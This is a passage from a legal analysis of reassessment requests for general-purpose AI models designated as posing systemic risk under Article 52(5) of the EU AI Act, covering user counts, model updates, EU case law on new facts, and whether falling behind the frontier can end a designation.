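They reject easier measures (download counts, stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and search volumes) because these don't show how many people in the EU use a model in a given month. They also reject surveys, because most people don't know which model they are talking to, let alone which version.

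The study's most useful point for a designated provider is that reach can fall. The researchers ask when a model drops below the trigger again, and think a status based on reach would need regular reassessment, perhaps monthly. Under Article 52(5), by contrast, the provider has to request reassessment and can do so only six months after the designation. The researchers also propose reporting duties, but leave open whether the Act allows anyone to impose them. A provider that may want to rely on falling reach should therefore start its own monthly count of EU users on the day of the designation and keep the method constant.

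However, the proposed method doesn't match the wording of criterion (f), because it counts people rather than businesses. A model with 12,000 small firms as customers and 60,000 people using it each month would meet the threshold for the legal presumption but fall far below a trigger in the millions. The method is closer to criterion (g), the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no figure. A provider could use low numbers under this method to argue that its model's impact is modest, but they wouldn't remove the presumption.

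### Which model the Commission examines

The Commission reassesses the model as it is now, including all changes the provider has made since designation. This follows from paragraph 23 of the Commission's guidelines, which treats an updated version as the same model if it comes from the same large pre-training run (the long initial training that builds general capabilities).

An update can therefore weaken a request. If the provider in the earlier example retrains its model in July and makes it much better at autonomous work, the AI Office will look at the July version in September, even if the provider asked for the reassessment only because it had lost customers. A provider planning both an update and a request has reason to consider which to do first, although the Commission could act on its own initiative if a model became more dangerous just after losing its status.

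Further training can also make the request useless. If the Commission designated a model after 4 × 10^24 operations of training and its provider uses another 7 × 10^24 to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the compute threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission. The model also has systemic-risk status under Article 51(1)(a), and a reassessment under Article 52(5) can't remove that status. The extra training counts even if recital 111 covers only compute used before deployment, because it comes before the updated version is deployed. The guidelines also tell providers to monitor their compute throughout the model's life.

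Making the model weaker is less straightforward. A provider might replace it with a distilled version (a smaller model trained to imitate the original) or a quantised one, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The guidelines say both techniques make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and adopt a broad notion of a model for that reason. A smaller version is therefore probably the same designated model with lower capabilities. The provider can cite those lower capabilities in its request, but it can't treat the version as a new model outside the designation. If some customers can still use the stronger original, the Commission would presumably assess that one.

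The broad notion of a model also affects how users are counted. Röttger and colleagues treat a single dated release of OpenAI's GPT-4o as a separate model. Under the guidelines, however, a provider would have to add up the users of all versions from the same pre-training run. Otherwise, it could make its reach appear to fall sharply just by moving everyone to an update.

A new pre-training run produces a new model, and the old model's designation doesn't extend to it. When a provider moves its customers to the new model, the old one loses its reach and becomes a good candidate for reassessment. The new model has systemic-risk status only if it meets the conditions of Article 51 itself.

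If another company modifies the model, it may become the provider of its own model, which the guidelines deal with separately. The guidelines don't specify whether users of the modified model still count towards the reach of the original.

### If the Commission amends Annex XIII

Article 52(4) lets the Commission amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating" its criteria. It would do this in a delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law and that the European Parliament and the Council can block.

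An amendment could change the outcome for a model that has itself stayed the same. If the Commission raised the figure in criterion (f) from 10,000 to 50,000 business users, the model with 15,000 would no longer fall under the presumption. If it set a demanding threshold for high-impact capabilities in text models, a model that missed it would have a stronger case on capabilities. Under general EU law an authority normally applies the rules in force when it takes its decision, so the new criteria should govern any reassessment that the Commission completes after the amendment takes effect, unless the delegated act provides otherwise. (Whether an amendment also counts as a *new reason* for making the request is a separate question.)

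Updated criteria could also work against providers, for example if the Commission lowered the figure or specified autonomy in a way that covered more models. The Commission probably couldn't add an unrelated factor, such as the provider's turnover, because it only has the power to specify and update the existing criteria.

A change to the compute threshold, which requires a delegated act under Article 51(3), would affect reassessments indirectly. Recital 111 describes designation as a way to cover models equivalent to those the threshold captures. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 operations, it would be comparing designated models with a stronger group, and some designated models might no longer be equivalent. If it lowered the threshold below a designated model's compute, the model would also gain systemic-risk status under Article 51(1)(a), and a reassessment could no longer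 remove that status.

Neither change seems imminent. Bertuzzi's MLex article *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports that, according to an internal document, the Commission "de-prioritized" the criteria for designating models in its plans for 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether de-prioritised measures would have to wait until after 2026. It lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models were likely to pass the existing one within months.

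## What counts as an objective, detailed and new reason

A reassessment request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". Neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines define these words, and no publicly known decision applies them. Most cases can still be resolved from the words' ordinary meaning, the drafts of the clause and EU case law on similar requests.

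### The three adjectives

A reason is *objective* if somebody other than the provider can check it. Account records showing that 8,000 business customers have left would qualify, but the provider's opinion that its model has become harmless would not. The evidence can come from the provider, because much of the Act depends on figures that only the provider has. For example, under paragraph 32 of the European Commission's guidelines, a provider notifying a model above the compute threshold should give its compute estimate to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. A reassessment request can likewise give a number and enough detail about the method for the AI Office to repeat the calculation.

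A reason is *detailed* if it names the Annex XIII criterion it concerns and shows with evidence what has changed. The Commission "shall take into account" the listed criteria, according to Prighter's *Annex XIII* page, so a reason unrelated to any of them is unlikely to affect the result. For example, invoices proving that adversarial testing costs a provider EUR 3 million a year probably wouldn't help, because the cost of compliance isn't a criterion.

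Courts usually try to give every word of a law some effect, so "new" should add something to "arisen since the designation decision", although the two look like the same requirement. "New" can sensibly be read as excluding reasons that the Commission has already examined. On that reading, a provider that cited a loss of customers in a failed request in December couldn't cite the same loss again in June, even though it came after the designation.

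(These definitions are inferences from ordinary usage and the purpose of the clause. The summary on the European Commission's Article 52 page speaks more loosely of "new evidence", which could include new evidence of an old fact, but the page warns that its summaries aren't legally binding.)

The Act is less clear about how much proof a request needs. For a rebuttal, it requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments", and under paragraph 37 of the guidelines these must "manifestly" call the presumption of high-impact capabilities into question. Article 52(5) contains neither phrase. The stricter standard makes sense for a rebuttal because the provider is arguing against a legal presumption, whereas a designation rests mostly on the Commission's own assessment. A request should therefore need only enough evidence to raise a serious question, which the Commission then answers in the reassessment.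 The Commission could, however, apply the stricter standard by analogy to the presumption about business users.

### How the clause entered the Act

Negotiators added the clause very late. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note dated 28 November, prepared national governments for the last trilogue, the negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission. Its draft of the procedure includes notification, rebuttal, designation and the public list, but no way to reopen a designation. Under that draft, a model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU could get systemic-risk status without any decision, and its provider could send a rebuttal.

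The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (6 December 2023) dropped this automatic route, so a model's reach could give it the status only through an official decision. The proposal still had no reassessment clause.

The clause appears in texts written after the trilogue ended on 8 December. The version on Algolia's page has placeholders such as "Annex YY", so it probably predates the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) of 26 January, in which the annex has a number. According to the Council's analysis, the technical work in January aligned the recitals with the articles agreed in the trilogue, so the negotiators probably agreed on the clause in the trilogue itself. Neither document explains who proposed it or why.

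The reassessment clause likely replaced a rebuttal that had been open to designated providers. The draft of 6 December still allowed a rebuttal from any provider whose model met point (a) or point (b) of the classification rule, and by then point (b) meant designation. The later texts restrict the rebuttal to point (a) and contain the reassessment clause. If designated providers got reassessment in exchange for the rebuttal, a provider could argue that reassessment should also cover mistakes in the original decision, as a rebuttal would have. But the negotiators could have kept the rebuttal wording if they had wanted that, and they instead wrote a clause about reasons that arise after the designation.

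The Council's January text requires "objective, *concrete* and new reasons", as does *Procedure* (2024), a web edition of the version that national ambassadors endorsed on 2 February. The published Act changed the wording once more, from "concrete" to "detailed". Lawyer-linguists, who check the wording of EU laws before publication, probably made this change. The Council had expressly left the text open to their revision, and two neighbouring changes are purely stylistic ("such request" became "such a request", and "this decision" became "that decision").

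The change from "concrete" to "detailed" makes little practical difference. "Our business users fell from 14,000 to 6,000" is a concrete reason, but it becomes detailed only when the provider adds how it counted them and over what period. The provider has to supply those details because the published word is binding. In practice it would have needed them anyway, because the Commission can decline to reassess and is unlikely to act on an unsupported number. The older word may still help a provider whose request the Commission rejects as too short. If the lawyer-linguists intended no change of substance, "detailed" means specific and documented, and doesn't require hundreds of pages.

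### Later facts, older facts and later arguments

Suppose the Commission designates a hosted model on 1 March 2027. In June, half of its business customers leave, a fact that arose after the designation. In July, the provider discovers that questions from an important benchmark had leaked into the training data before the designation, so the model's high score in January meant little. In August, the provider's new lawyers argue that the Commission gave too much weight to the number of parameters, which is a new argument about old facts.

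EU courts have dealt with similar problems for decades, because companies often ask an authority to reopen a decision after missing the deadline for challenging it. A useful example is *Compañía Internacional de Pesca y Derivados (Inpesca) SA v Commission* (2001), decided by the Court of First Instance (now the General Court). Inpesca, a Spanish fishing company, had asked for about 217 million pesetas towards a tuna freezer ship. The Commission refused twice for lack of funds, the second time in 1991, and Inpesca sued too late. In 1998 it asked the Commission to reconsider.

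The court restated a rule that it traced back to *Snupat v High Authority* (1961): an authority must reconsider a final decision if the request relies on *substantial new facts*. Each part of that phrase has its own test:

- A fact is *new* if neither the applicant nor the authority knew of it, or was in a position to know of it, at the time of the earlier decision. The court took this from *Yasse v EIB* (1999). A fact that emerged only after the decision meets the test all the more clearly, as in *Esly v Commission* (1985).
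- A fact is *substantial* if it can substantially alter the applicant's situation on which the earlier decision was based, a test from *Becker v Commission* (1986).

Inpesca relied on three developments, and none succeeded. The first was a proposal for a new fisheries regulation, which couldn't alter Inpesca's situation because it wasn't yet law. The final regulation also changed nothing for an application that the Commission had already rejected. The second was a set of recent judgments. Under *Ferrandi v Commission* (1991), a judgment that makes a legal assessment of facts can never be a new fact by itself. The third was money that the Commission was recovering from other companies. Even if the Commission had recovered all of it, the budget rules would have prevented it from spending the money on a project it had rejected in an earlier year.

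The loss of customers in June qualifies under both the case law and Article 52(5). The lawyers' argument in August fails under both because nothing about the model has changed, and the provider could have made the same argument before the designation or in court. According to the headnotes of a 1995 judgment on Lexploria, a company that misses the deadline for going to court can't restart it by asking for reconsideration.

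The leaked benchmark is a harder case. Under the case law it can be a new fact, provided that neither side could have discovered the leak before March. The wording of Article 52(5) seems narrower, since the leak itself didn't *arise* after the designation. Other EU rules expressly cover late discoveries. A party can ask the General Court to revise a judgment "on discovery of a fact" that was decisive and previously unknown, as the General Court's *KQ v Council and Others* (2025) explains. The Digital Markets Act has a separate ground for decisions based on incorrect information. After an accepted rebuttal, paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines requires a new notification if the facts change or if the original information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading, but Article 52(5) has an equivalent only for changed facts.

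A provider could reply that the clause requires new *reasons*, not new facts. Nobody can rely on an unknown fact, so the leak arguably became a reason only in July. It would also be odd to maintain a designation once both sides agree that an important part of its basis was wrong. This is a respectable argument, but the narrower reading better fits a procedure for deciding whether a model can "still" be considered to present systemic risks. The point remains open until the Commission or a court decides it.

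If the narrower reading is correct, the provider might still rely on the general case law. In *Inpesca*, the Commission had refused reconsideration because the fisheries regulation allowed it only once. The Court of First Instance rejected that ground because reconsideration under the regulation and reconsideration based on substantial new facts had different legal bases and purposes. A provider could make the same argument about Article 52(5), and the general rule has no six-month wait. The Commission would probably answer that the fisheries rule merely moved unfunded applications to the next year's budget, whereas Article 52(5) governs the same kind of request as the general rule and was meant to replace it. It isn't clear which argument would succeed.

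### New since which decision?

If the Commission maintains a designation after a reassessment, the provider must wait six months from "that decision" before making another request. But the requirement for new reasons refers only to "the designation decision", so it is unclear whether the reasons in a second request must be new since the original designation or since the latest decision.

The case for counting from the latest decision is that it rests on a fresh examination. Under *Inpesca*, a decision is merely confirmatory if it adds nothing new to an earlier one and no re-examination came before it. The headnotes in BAILII's *Joined cases T-191/96 and T-106/97* (1999), a food-aid dispute, likewise treat reconsideration on new evidence as relevant to whether a decision is confirmatory. A decision to maintain a designation after a full reassessment should therefore count as a decision in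 its own right, and it covers everything the Commission examined up to that day.

But the clause uses different expressions for the two decisions, and the literal reading gives sensible results as long as "new" excludes reasons the Commission has already examined. Suppose the Commission maintains the designation on 1 December 2027 and the provider makes a second request in June 2028. The provider couldn't rely again on the customers who left in June 2027, but it could rely on an evaluation from October 2027 that the Commission never saw. The Commission might object that the provider should have sent the evaluation while the reassessment was still open.

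The literal reading is probably correct, but a provider can usually avoid the issue by citing at least one change since the latest decision. If its business users fell from 14,000 at designation to 11,000 in December and 8,000 the following June, the fall below the 10,000-user presumption threshold is new on either reading.

### Six hard cases

A fall in business users is the clearest example of a new reason. It happens after the designation, it concerns criterion (f), and the AI Office can check it against account records. The Act sets no minimum size for the fall, but the *Becker* test is a sensible guide to what will persuade the Commission. A fall from 14,000 to 13,500 users is new and objective, but it would hardly change the assessment.

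Withdrawing a tool also qualifies, even though the provider causes the change. Article 52(5) requires a reason to have *arisen*, which doesn't exclude changes the provider makes on purpose. The withdrawal may still not persuade the Commission, because tools are easy to restore.

An independent evaluation with lower scores probably qualifies if the test didn't exist at the time of designation. Although the model's abilities are not new, criterion (e) refers to benchmarks and evaluations themselves, so a new evaluation changes something the Commission has to take into account. The argument is weaker if the provider could have commissioned the same test before the designation, because it could have known the result then. The provider should also disclose every evaluation it commissioned, because if it pays for ten and submits only the lowest score, that score reflects the selection more than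 the model's abilities.

An error in the original compute estimate generally doesn't qualify. The Commission may have to infer compute from indirect figures, so it could easily estimate 8 × 10^24 operations for a model whose true figure was 4 × 10^24. But the true figure hasn't changed since the designation, and the provider, which had the records all along, should have corrected the estimate before the designation or challenged the decision in court. The provider is unlikely to succeed under the general case law either, for the same reason.

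The provider should still report such an error immediately, because the Commission may face consequences if it ignores a known mistake. In *Cobrecaf v Commission* (1995; headnotes on BAILII), a fisheries aid case that included a claim for damages, the court found an "obvious lack of care" in the Commission's handling of a calculation error of which it was "perfectly aware".

An amendment to Annex XIII qualifies if it changes the provider's position. This follows from how the court treated the fisheries regulation in *Inpesca*, and "reasons" is wide enough to include a change in the law. A higher figure in criterion (f), for example, would be a new reason only for a model that no longer reached it. A proposal to raise the figure wouldn't count. A new judgment on what "high-impact capabilities" means wouldn't count by itself either, if a court applied *Ferrandi* here. Revised guidelines, which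 aren't binding law, probably wouldn't count by themselves, though the Commission would struggle to explain why it had ignored its own new interpretation.

Withdrawing a hosted model from the EU market is a strong new reason, because its registered users in the EU fall to zero. Withdrawal doesn't end the designation automatically, because the Act defines placing on the market as the *first* making available of a model, which a later exit doesn't undo. A provider that wants a clear end to its status therefore has reason to request a reassessment. The Commission may want to know whether the provider intends to return and whether EU customers can still reach the model through another company's product. Withdrawal is a much weaker reason for an open-weight model, because downloaded copies stay in use.

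### Are new safeguards a reason?

The change a responsible provider is most likely to have made is to add safeguards. For example, the provider of a model that can give useful instructions for growing a dangerous virus might add a filter that reliably blocks such questions, then show six months later that nobody has got past it. That evidence is recent, and the AI Office can check it.

Paragraph 40 of the European Commission's guidelines rules out arguments based on risk mitigations in rebuttals, whether the provider has already introduced the mitigations or only plans to. The provider can instead count them towards its duty to mitigate risks under Article 55.

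There are decent arguments against extending this to reassessments. A rebuttal must rest on the model's "specific characteristics", which arguably don't include a filter on the provider's servers, but Article 52(5) contains no such restriction. A rebuttal also often comes before the model's release, when nobody knows how well its safeguards will work, while a reassessment request can include months of experience. Finally, the recital on systemic risks in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, which survives in recital 110 of the Act, lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence these risks, so guardrails that are hard to remove should reduce them.

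The arguments for extending it are stronger. If safeguards could end a designation, they would also end the duty to maintain them. The provider could then switch off the filter to save money or please its customers, and the Commission would have to designate the model again. Months of good results show that the provider is managing the risk well, as Article 55 requires, but not that the risk would be absent without the filter. The recital explains what makes systemic risks larger or smaller, but Article 52(5) ties the reassessment to the Annex XIII criteria, which don't include safeguards. The Commission will therefore most likely reject safeguards as a reason, and a court would probably agree.

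Changes to the model itself can still count. Retraining the model so that it no longer has the dangerous knowledge reduces a capability, and new evaluations under criterion (e) can show this. A practical test is whether the capability returns when someone removes the measure, as it does at once with a filter. After retraining it may not return, but the provider would need evaluators who tried hard to restore it, for instance by training the model further on virology texts. Some methods only suppress the knowledge without removing it, and the Commission could fairly apply paragraph 40 to those.

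### What a sufficient request would contain

The Commission's guidelines don't list the contents of a request. Since the provider has to answer every ground in the designation decision, the request can follow the order of those grounds, as in the table below. The table uses invented figures for the hosted model that the Commission designated in March 2027.

| Ground in the decision | March 2027 | September 2027 | Evidence |
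|---|---|---|---|
| Business users, criterion (f) | 14,000 | 6,000 | Monthly counts of registered EU accounts by a constant method, which an auditor has checked |
| Autonomous programming, criterion (e) | Completed 60% of long tasks | Completed 25% on a test first published in June | The tester's full report, with the model version, the tools and the number of attempts |
| Access to tools, criterion (e) | Could run code and browse the web | Can only browse | Records of the change, and results from retesting without the tool |

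The provider should date each change and explain why it matters to the overall assessment. A provider that has already been through a reassessment should also mark what the Commission hasn't yet seen.

Unfavourable changes belong in the request as well. If the provider has added image input or improved the model's mathematical ability since March, the AI Office will probably find out, and an omission would make the rest of the request less credible. Updated technical documentation is a convenient way to cover the criteria that haven't changed.

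The provider should put facts that predate the designation but came to light after it, such as the leaked benchmark, under a separate heading, so that the Commission does not dismiss the whole request as an attempt to reargue the original decision. There the provider can argue that the discovery is a new reason under Article 52(5) and, in the alternative, ask for reconsideration under the general case law. It should also explain why neither side could have known these facts earlier.

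An authorised representative can file the request for the provider through EU SEND, according to the European Commission's page for providers. Customer lists and unpublished test results are usually trade secrets, so the provider should mark them as confidential and say which parts the Commission may quote in its decision.

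## Whether falling behind the frontier is a new reason

An AI model that stays the same falls behind when competitors release better ones. If falling behind counts as a new reason, almost every designated provider will eventually have one, even if it has kept all its customers and tools. Neither Article 52(5) nor paragraph 47 of the Commission's guidelines mentions this possibility, so the answer has to come from the Act's definitions and what the Commission has written about them elsewhere.

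A lag raises three separate questions: whether it is admissible as an objective, detailed and new reason, whether it obliges the Commission to reassess the model, and whether it should end the designation. It is probably admissible. It doesn't oblige the Commission to reassess, since no reason does. And it should end a designation only if the designation rests on capability and the model has fallen well behind in every field that the Commission was worried about. (These answers are inferences, and no publicly known decision tests them.)

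### The argument

The case for admitting a lag has four premises:

1. When the Commission designates a model for its capabilities, it finds them equivalent to high-impact capabilities.
2. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models.
3. The most advanced models keep improving, so the level that a model has to match keeps rising.
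4. The release of stronger models after the designation is a later fact that anybody can check.

If all of this is true, a provider whose model has dropped out of the leading group has an objective and new reason to request reassessment, and it can make that reason detailed by adding test results.

### Equivalent to what?

Article 51(1)(b) makes designation a comparison, since it requires capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those under point (a). Article 52(5) doesn't repeat that word, and its test is only whether the model still presents systemic risks on the basis of the Annex XIII criteria. But according to the annex's opening words, as Prighter reproduces them, the Commission applies those criteria "for the purpose of determining" that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. A reassessment on the same criteria should therefore be a comparison too.

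The argument that falling behind the frontier is a new reason applies only to designations that rest at least partly on capability. The Commission can also designate a model for its impact, which doesn't fall when rivals improve. A model with 14,000 business customers on the day a competitor releases something better still has about 14,000 the day after. If the better model eventually takes half of those customers, the provider can cite that loss as a different reason, which is much easier to prove.

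A less obvious objection comes from recital 111. On the European Commission's page, the recital describes designated models as equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold", meaning models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is far below the frontier. It dates from 2023, as Bertuzzi points out, so a model could be years behind the leaders and still match the weakest models above it. If the Commission applied this standard, falling behind the best models would not matter until the threshold rose.

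The recital probably doesn't settle the matter. Article 51(1)(b) refers to the capabilities in point (a), and the threshold only creates a presumption about those. In its FAQ, the European Commission compares designated models' capabilities with "those of the most advanced models". The threshold has also become a poor proxy for the frontier, because too many models may exceed it for all of them to be the most advanced. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warned that on aggressive projections hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations by 2026.

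### The two readings of "recorded"

The definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, but gives no date. It could mean the capabilities on record when the Commission designated the model. On this fixed reading, a model that matched the best models when it was designated in March 2027 has high-impact capabilities permanently, because later releases don't change what was on record that month. The definition could also mean the capabilities on record whenever someone applies it. On this moving reading, a reassessment in 2028 compares the model with the best models of 2028.

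The fixed reading has some merit because it spares the Commission from revisiting a decision every time a competitor launches a product. It also leaves providers plenty of grounds for a request under Article 52(5), since they can still rely on lost users, withdrawn tools or new tests of their own models.

But it treats identical models differently. Suppose one model matches the frontier in 2027 and gets designated, and another company releases an equally capable model in 2029, when the leaders are far ahead. On the fixed reading the older model has high-impact capabilities and the newer one doesn't, although they can do exactly the same things. The fixed reading also fits badly with the word "still" in Article 52(5). And "recorded" has a sensible function without it: it confines the comparison to capabilities that somebody has measured, and keeps out rumours and forecasts. (That explanation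 of the word is an inference from the text.)

Legal commentary on the definition points towards the moving reading, though critically. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) calls the definition "recursive" and objects that the Act uses past models as benchmarks and keeps revising the standard as new ones appear. Carey assumes that the standard moves, and argues that the category therefore shifts continually and gives providers little certainty in advance. A provider that finds this unfair when its model enters the category may benefit from it later, once the model has fallen behind the frontier.

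### What the Commission's guidelines add

In paragraph 38 of its guidelines, the European Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve", and it doesn't consider the definition to refer to a fixed level. It also equates having high-impact capabilities with being among the most advanced models. Paragraph 5 describes systemic risks as specific to "the most advanced" models. Of the Commission's published statements, these are the most useful to a provider with an ageing model.

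Paragraphs 37 to 39, however, explain how the Commission judges rebuttals, and in paragraph 39 it asks whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". One could infer that the Commission compares each model with its rivals only once, when it enters the category. This is what happens to models above the compute threshold, whose providers cannot contest their status later. The Commission could argue that designated models should be treated no better.

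This reads too much into paragraph 39. The definition in Article 3(64) applies throughout the Act, so its meaning shouldn't depend on the procedure in which somebody invokes it. What changes is the date. A rebuttal accompanies a notification, so the Commission looks at the leading models of that moment. A reassessment takes place later, and the same approach would have the Commission look at the leading models of the later date. (This too is an inference, since paragraph 47 doesn't say how the Commission would compare models in a reassessment.)

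Other parts of the rebuttal procedure apply less well to reassessment requests. Under paragraph 35, a provider can support a rebuttal with forecasts, for instance by extrapolating from smaller models. In a reassessment request, a forecast that the model will be obsolete by next spring is of little use, because the reason hasn't arisen yet. Paragraph 39 gives weight to how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model that the Commission designated at 4 × 10^24 operations doesn't exceed it, but the Commission knew that when it took the decision, so the provider can present only the model's growing distance from the leaders as new.

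A provider whose model is only slightly behind the frontier will probably fail, whether or not the Commission applies paragraph 37's stricter standard of proof for rebuttals to reassessment requests. "Equivalence" is a loose term, and a model that scores two points below the leading group on a noisy test is still equivalent to it in any ordinary sense.

### Progress that everybody expected

In March 2027, both the Commission and the provider will know that better models are coming. Under the *Inpesca* case law, a fact that either side could already have known isn't new. The Commission could therefore argue that the model's obsolescence was predictable, and that it designated the model knowing it would fall behind.

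The Commission could have predicted that better models would appear, but it couldn't have known which ones, when, or how much better they would be, so it couldn't have compared the designated model with them. Article 52(5) also requires the reasons to have arisen since the designation, but doesn't require them to be surprising. Software companies often lose customers, yet nobody would reject a large fall in business users as a new reason just because the Commission might have predicted it.

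The objection is stronger if the designation decision addresses the expected pace of progress. Suppose the Commission writes that the model's skill in virology will remain a concern even after general-purpose models have doubled their programming scores. When the scores do double, the provider needs to point to something more than the doubling, because the Commission has already explained why it makes no difference.

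The Commission might also object that a competitor's release is a fact about the competitor, whereas the *Becker* test requires the new fact to alter the applicant's own situation. But where the designation rests on a comparison, the provider's situation includes its position relative to others. If the decision relied on a finding that the model was within three points of the leaders, and it is now 30 points behind, the finding is out of date even though the model's own score hasn't changed.

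The provider should compare its model with released models that have published results. A leading laboratory may have a much stronger model on its own servers, but the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes unreleased research models, so on that wording the provider can't count it as part of the frontier.

None of the objections defeats the argument that falling behind the frontier can be a new reason. They do show why a list of newer models isn't enough on its own, and why the Commission may accept the reason as admissible but still find it unconvincing.

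### A dangerous model stays dangerous

The best argument against ending a designation because a model has fallen behind the frontier is that the release of a better model doesn't make the older one safer. A model that could help a moderately skilled person grow a dangerous virus in 2027 could still do so in 2029. Ending the designation would end the provider's duties under Article 55, and the provider could then switch off the filter that blocks questions about viruses.

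The provider can point to the definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Once dozens of ordinary models can give the same help, the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced ones. It may be just as serious, but the definition wasn't meant to cover it.

This is a fairly strong reading of the text, but its strength as a safety argument depends on the other models available. If comparable models are free to download and have no safeguards, another unfiltered model adds little danger. But if every comparable model still has systemic-risk status and a working filter, the first to leave the category becomes the easiest to misuse. A provider that wants to persuade the AI Office should therefore show what less regulated models can already do, not only what the leading models can do.

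Risk can also fall because the world changes around a model. Erben and colleagues note that a model may stop being risky because other AI models help to defend against it or because society has become more resilient. This is plausible for hacking: if newer models have found and fixed the security holes that the old one could exploit, its hacking skill is much less useful to an attacker. It is less plausible for biology, since human immune systems can't be updated like software. Erben and colleagues also concede that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk is poorly understood. Changes around a model can also increase its risk. Carey gives the example of a model below the compute threshold that could still pose a systemic risk if somebody integrated it into critical infrastructure, which can happen to an old model as easily as to a new one.

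Part of the disagreement is about what the category is for. Erben and colleagues ask whether the aim is to examine the first models that reach a new level, to learn what is coming, or to cover every model that has reached that level. On the first view, regulators should turn to newer models as the frontier advances, and falling behind is a strong reason to remove a model's designation. On the second, the level that matters is the one at which serious harm becomes possible, which need not rise with every new model.

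The definition of high-impact capabilities favours the first view, because it refers to the most advanced models and not to any level of danger. The definition of systemic risk gives some support to the second, because it refers to foreseeable harm to health and public security. The Commission could try to combine the two by keeping the designation on the ground of "impact" and arguing that the ability to cause a major disaster is an impact equivalent to that of a frontier model. This would stretch the meaning of the word, since the impact criteria in Annex XIII concern users and market reach. A court might still be reluctant to order the Commission to lift the designation if there was good evidence that the model was dangerous.

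### How fast the frontier moves

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5%. If a later agent scored 40% and the first agent did not improve, the first agent's score would be one-sixteenth of the leading score.

But suppose two other agents scored 20% at that point. It would be odd to conclude that the models behind them were no longer among the most advanced because a newer one scored twice as high. A provider therefore proves little by showing that its model scores half as high as the current leader. The definition refers to the most advanced *models*, in the plural, so the relevant comparison is with the weaker members of the leading group.

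Training compute gives a rough measure of the frontier's actual pace. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, or slightly more than a doubling every six months. The table applies that trend to the hosted model that the Commission designated on 1 March 2027, partly for its autonomous programming. It uses the dates from the earlier calendar, which assumes that the Commission completes a first reassessment on 1 December 2027 and maintains the designation. The test scores are invented, and the table assumes that the provider doesn't change its model.

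| Date | Stage | Compute of the leading models (March 2027 = 1) | Designated model's score on long programming tasks | Scores of the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Designation | 1 | 60% | 58–70% |
| 1 September 2027 | First request | 2.0–2.2 | 60% | 66–80% |
| 1 June 2028 | Second request | 5.7–7.5 | 60% | 85–95% |

In September 2027 the model is six points below the weakest member of the leading group. This is a new fact, but a modest improvement could close the gap, and the Commission could reasonably call the model equivalent. By June 2028 the gap is 25 points, and the provider has a serious case on this ground.

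The compute column is only a guide to how fast the frontier is moving. The trend may not continue, and compute predicts average performance across many tasks better than performance on any particular one. Developers also learn to get more out of the same compute, so capabilities can rise faster than one would estimate from compute alone.

A provider has some reason to wait. If it files a weak request in September and the Commission reassesses and maintains the designation in December, it can't ask again until June. By waiting, it can file a stronger request in January.

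### How large a lag, and on which tests?

Neither the Act nor the guidelines set a minimum lag. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, another of the external studies, offer the most concrete method. They took the results of more than 30 models on four tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (programming). A statistical technique called principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of results that best captures the differences between the models. With each result as a fraction of 1, the formula is:

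score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The authority then picks a reference model on the border of the category, and every model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. The paper's example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which puts the threshold at 0.99.

An example with invented results shows how a model can fall below the line without changing. A model that gets 78%, 55%, 70% and 92% on the four tests scores 2.01, well above the line. If the authority later chooses a stronger reference model, with results of 86%, 80%, 95% and 96%, the line moves to 3.69 and the first model is well below it.

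Hobbhahn and colleagues intend this to happen. They recommend updating the tests and the cutoff every six months, and accept that some models "may no longer be considered" to have high-impact capabilities afterwards. The new cutoff should separate the least capable of the most advanced models from the most capable of the rest. This is close to what a provider with a lagging model would want to argue. But the study leaves open whether the method is suitable for legal classification, and it leaves the choice of reference model to the authority. A provider therefore can't pick whichever reference model favours it, but it can show how its model compares with several plausible candidates and let the AI Office choose.

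The choice of tests matters as much as the size of the gap. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a test once the three best models are within one percentage point of its maximum, because its scores no longer distinguish good models. They already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval had reached that point. On such a test, a model from 2027 might score 98% and its much stronger successors 99%, so the scores would barely show the lag. An extremely hard test can exaggerate the lag, since a single new model can make all the others look obsolete.

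Measuring the lag in time may therefore be more informative. The lag is then the time since the leading models first reached the designated model's current score. If they first reached 60% in January 2027 and the designated model scores 60% in June 2028, it is about 17 months behind. This measure depends less on how a particular test spaces out its scores, but it requires test results from several dates.

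A lag of more than a year, on several demanding tests that include those in the designation decision, would be difficult for the Commission to dismiss. A lag of three months on one test would not. Between the two, much depends on whether the gap is growing and on what the model can still do. (These figures are a judgement about what would persuade and have no basis in any rule.)

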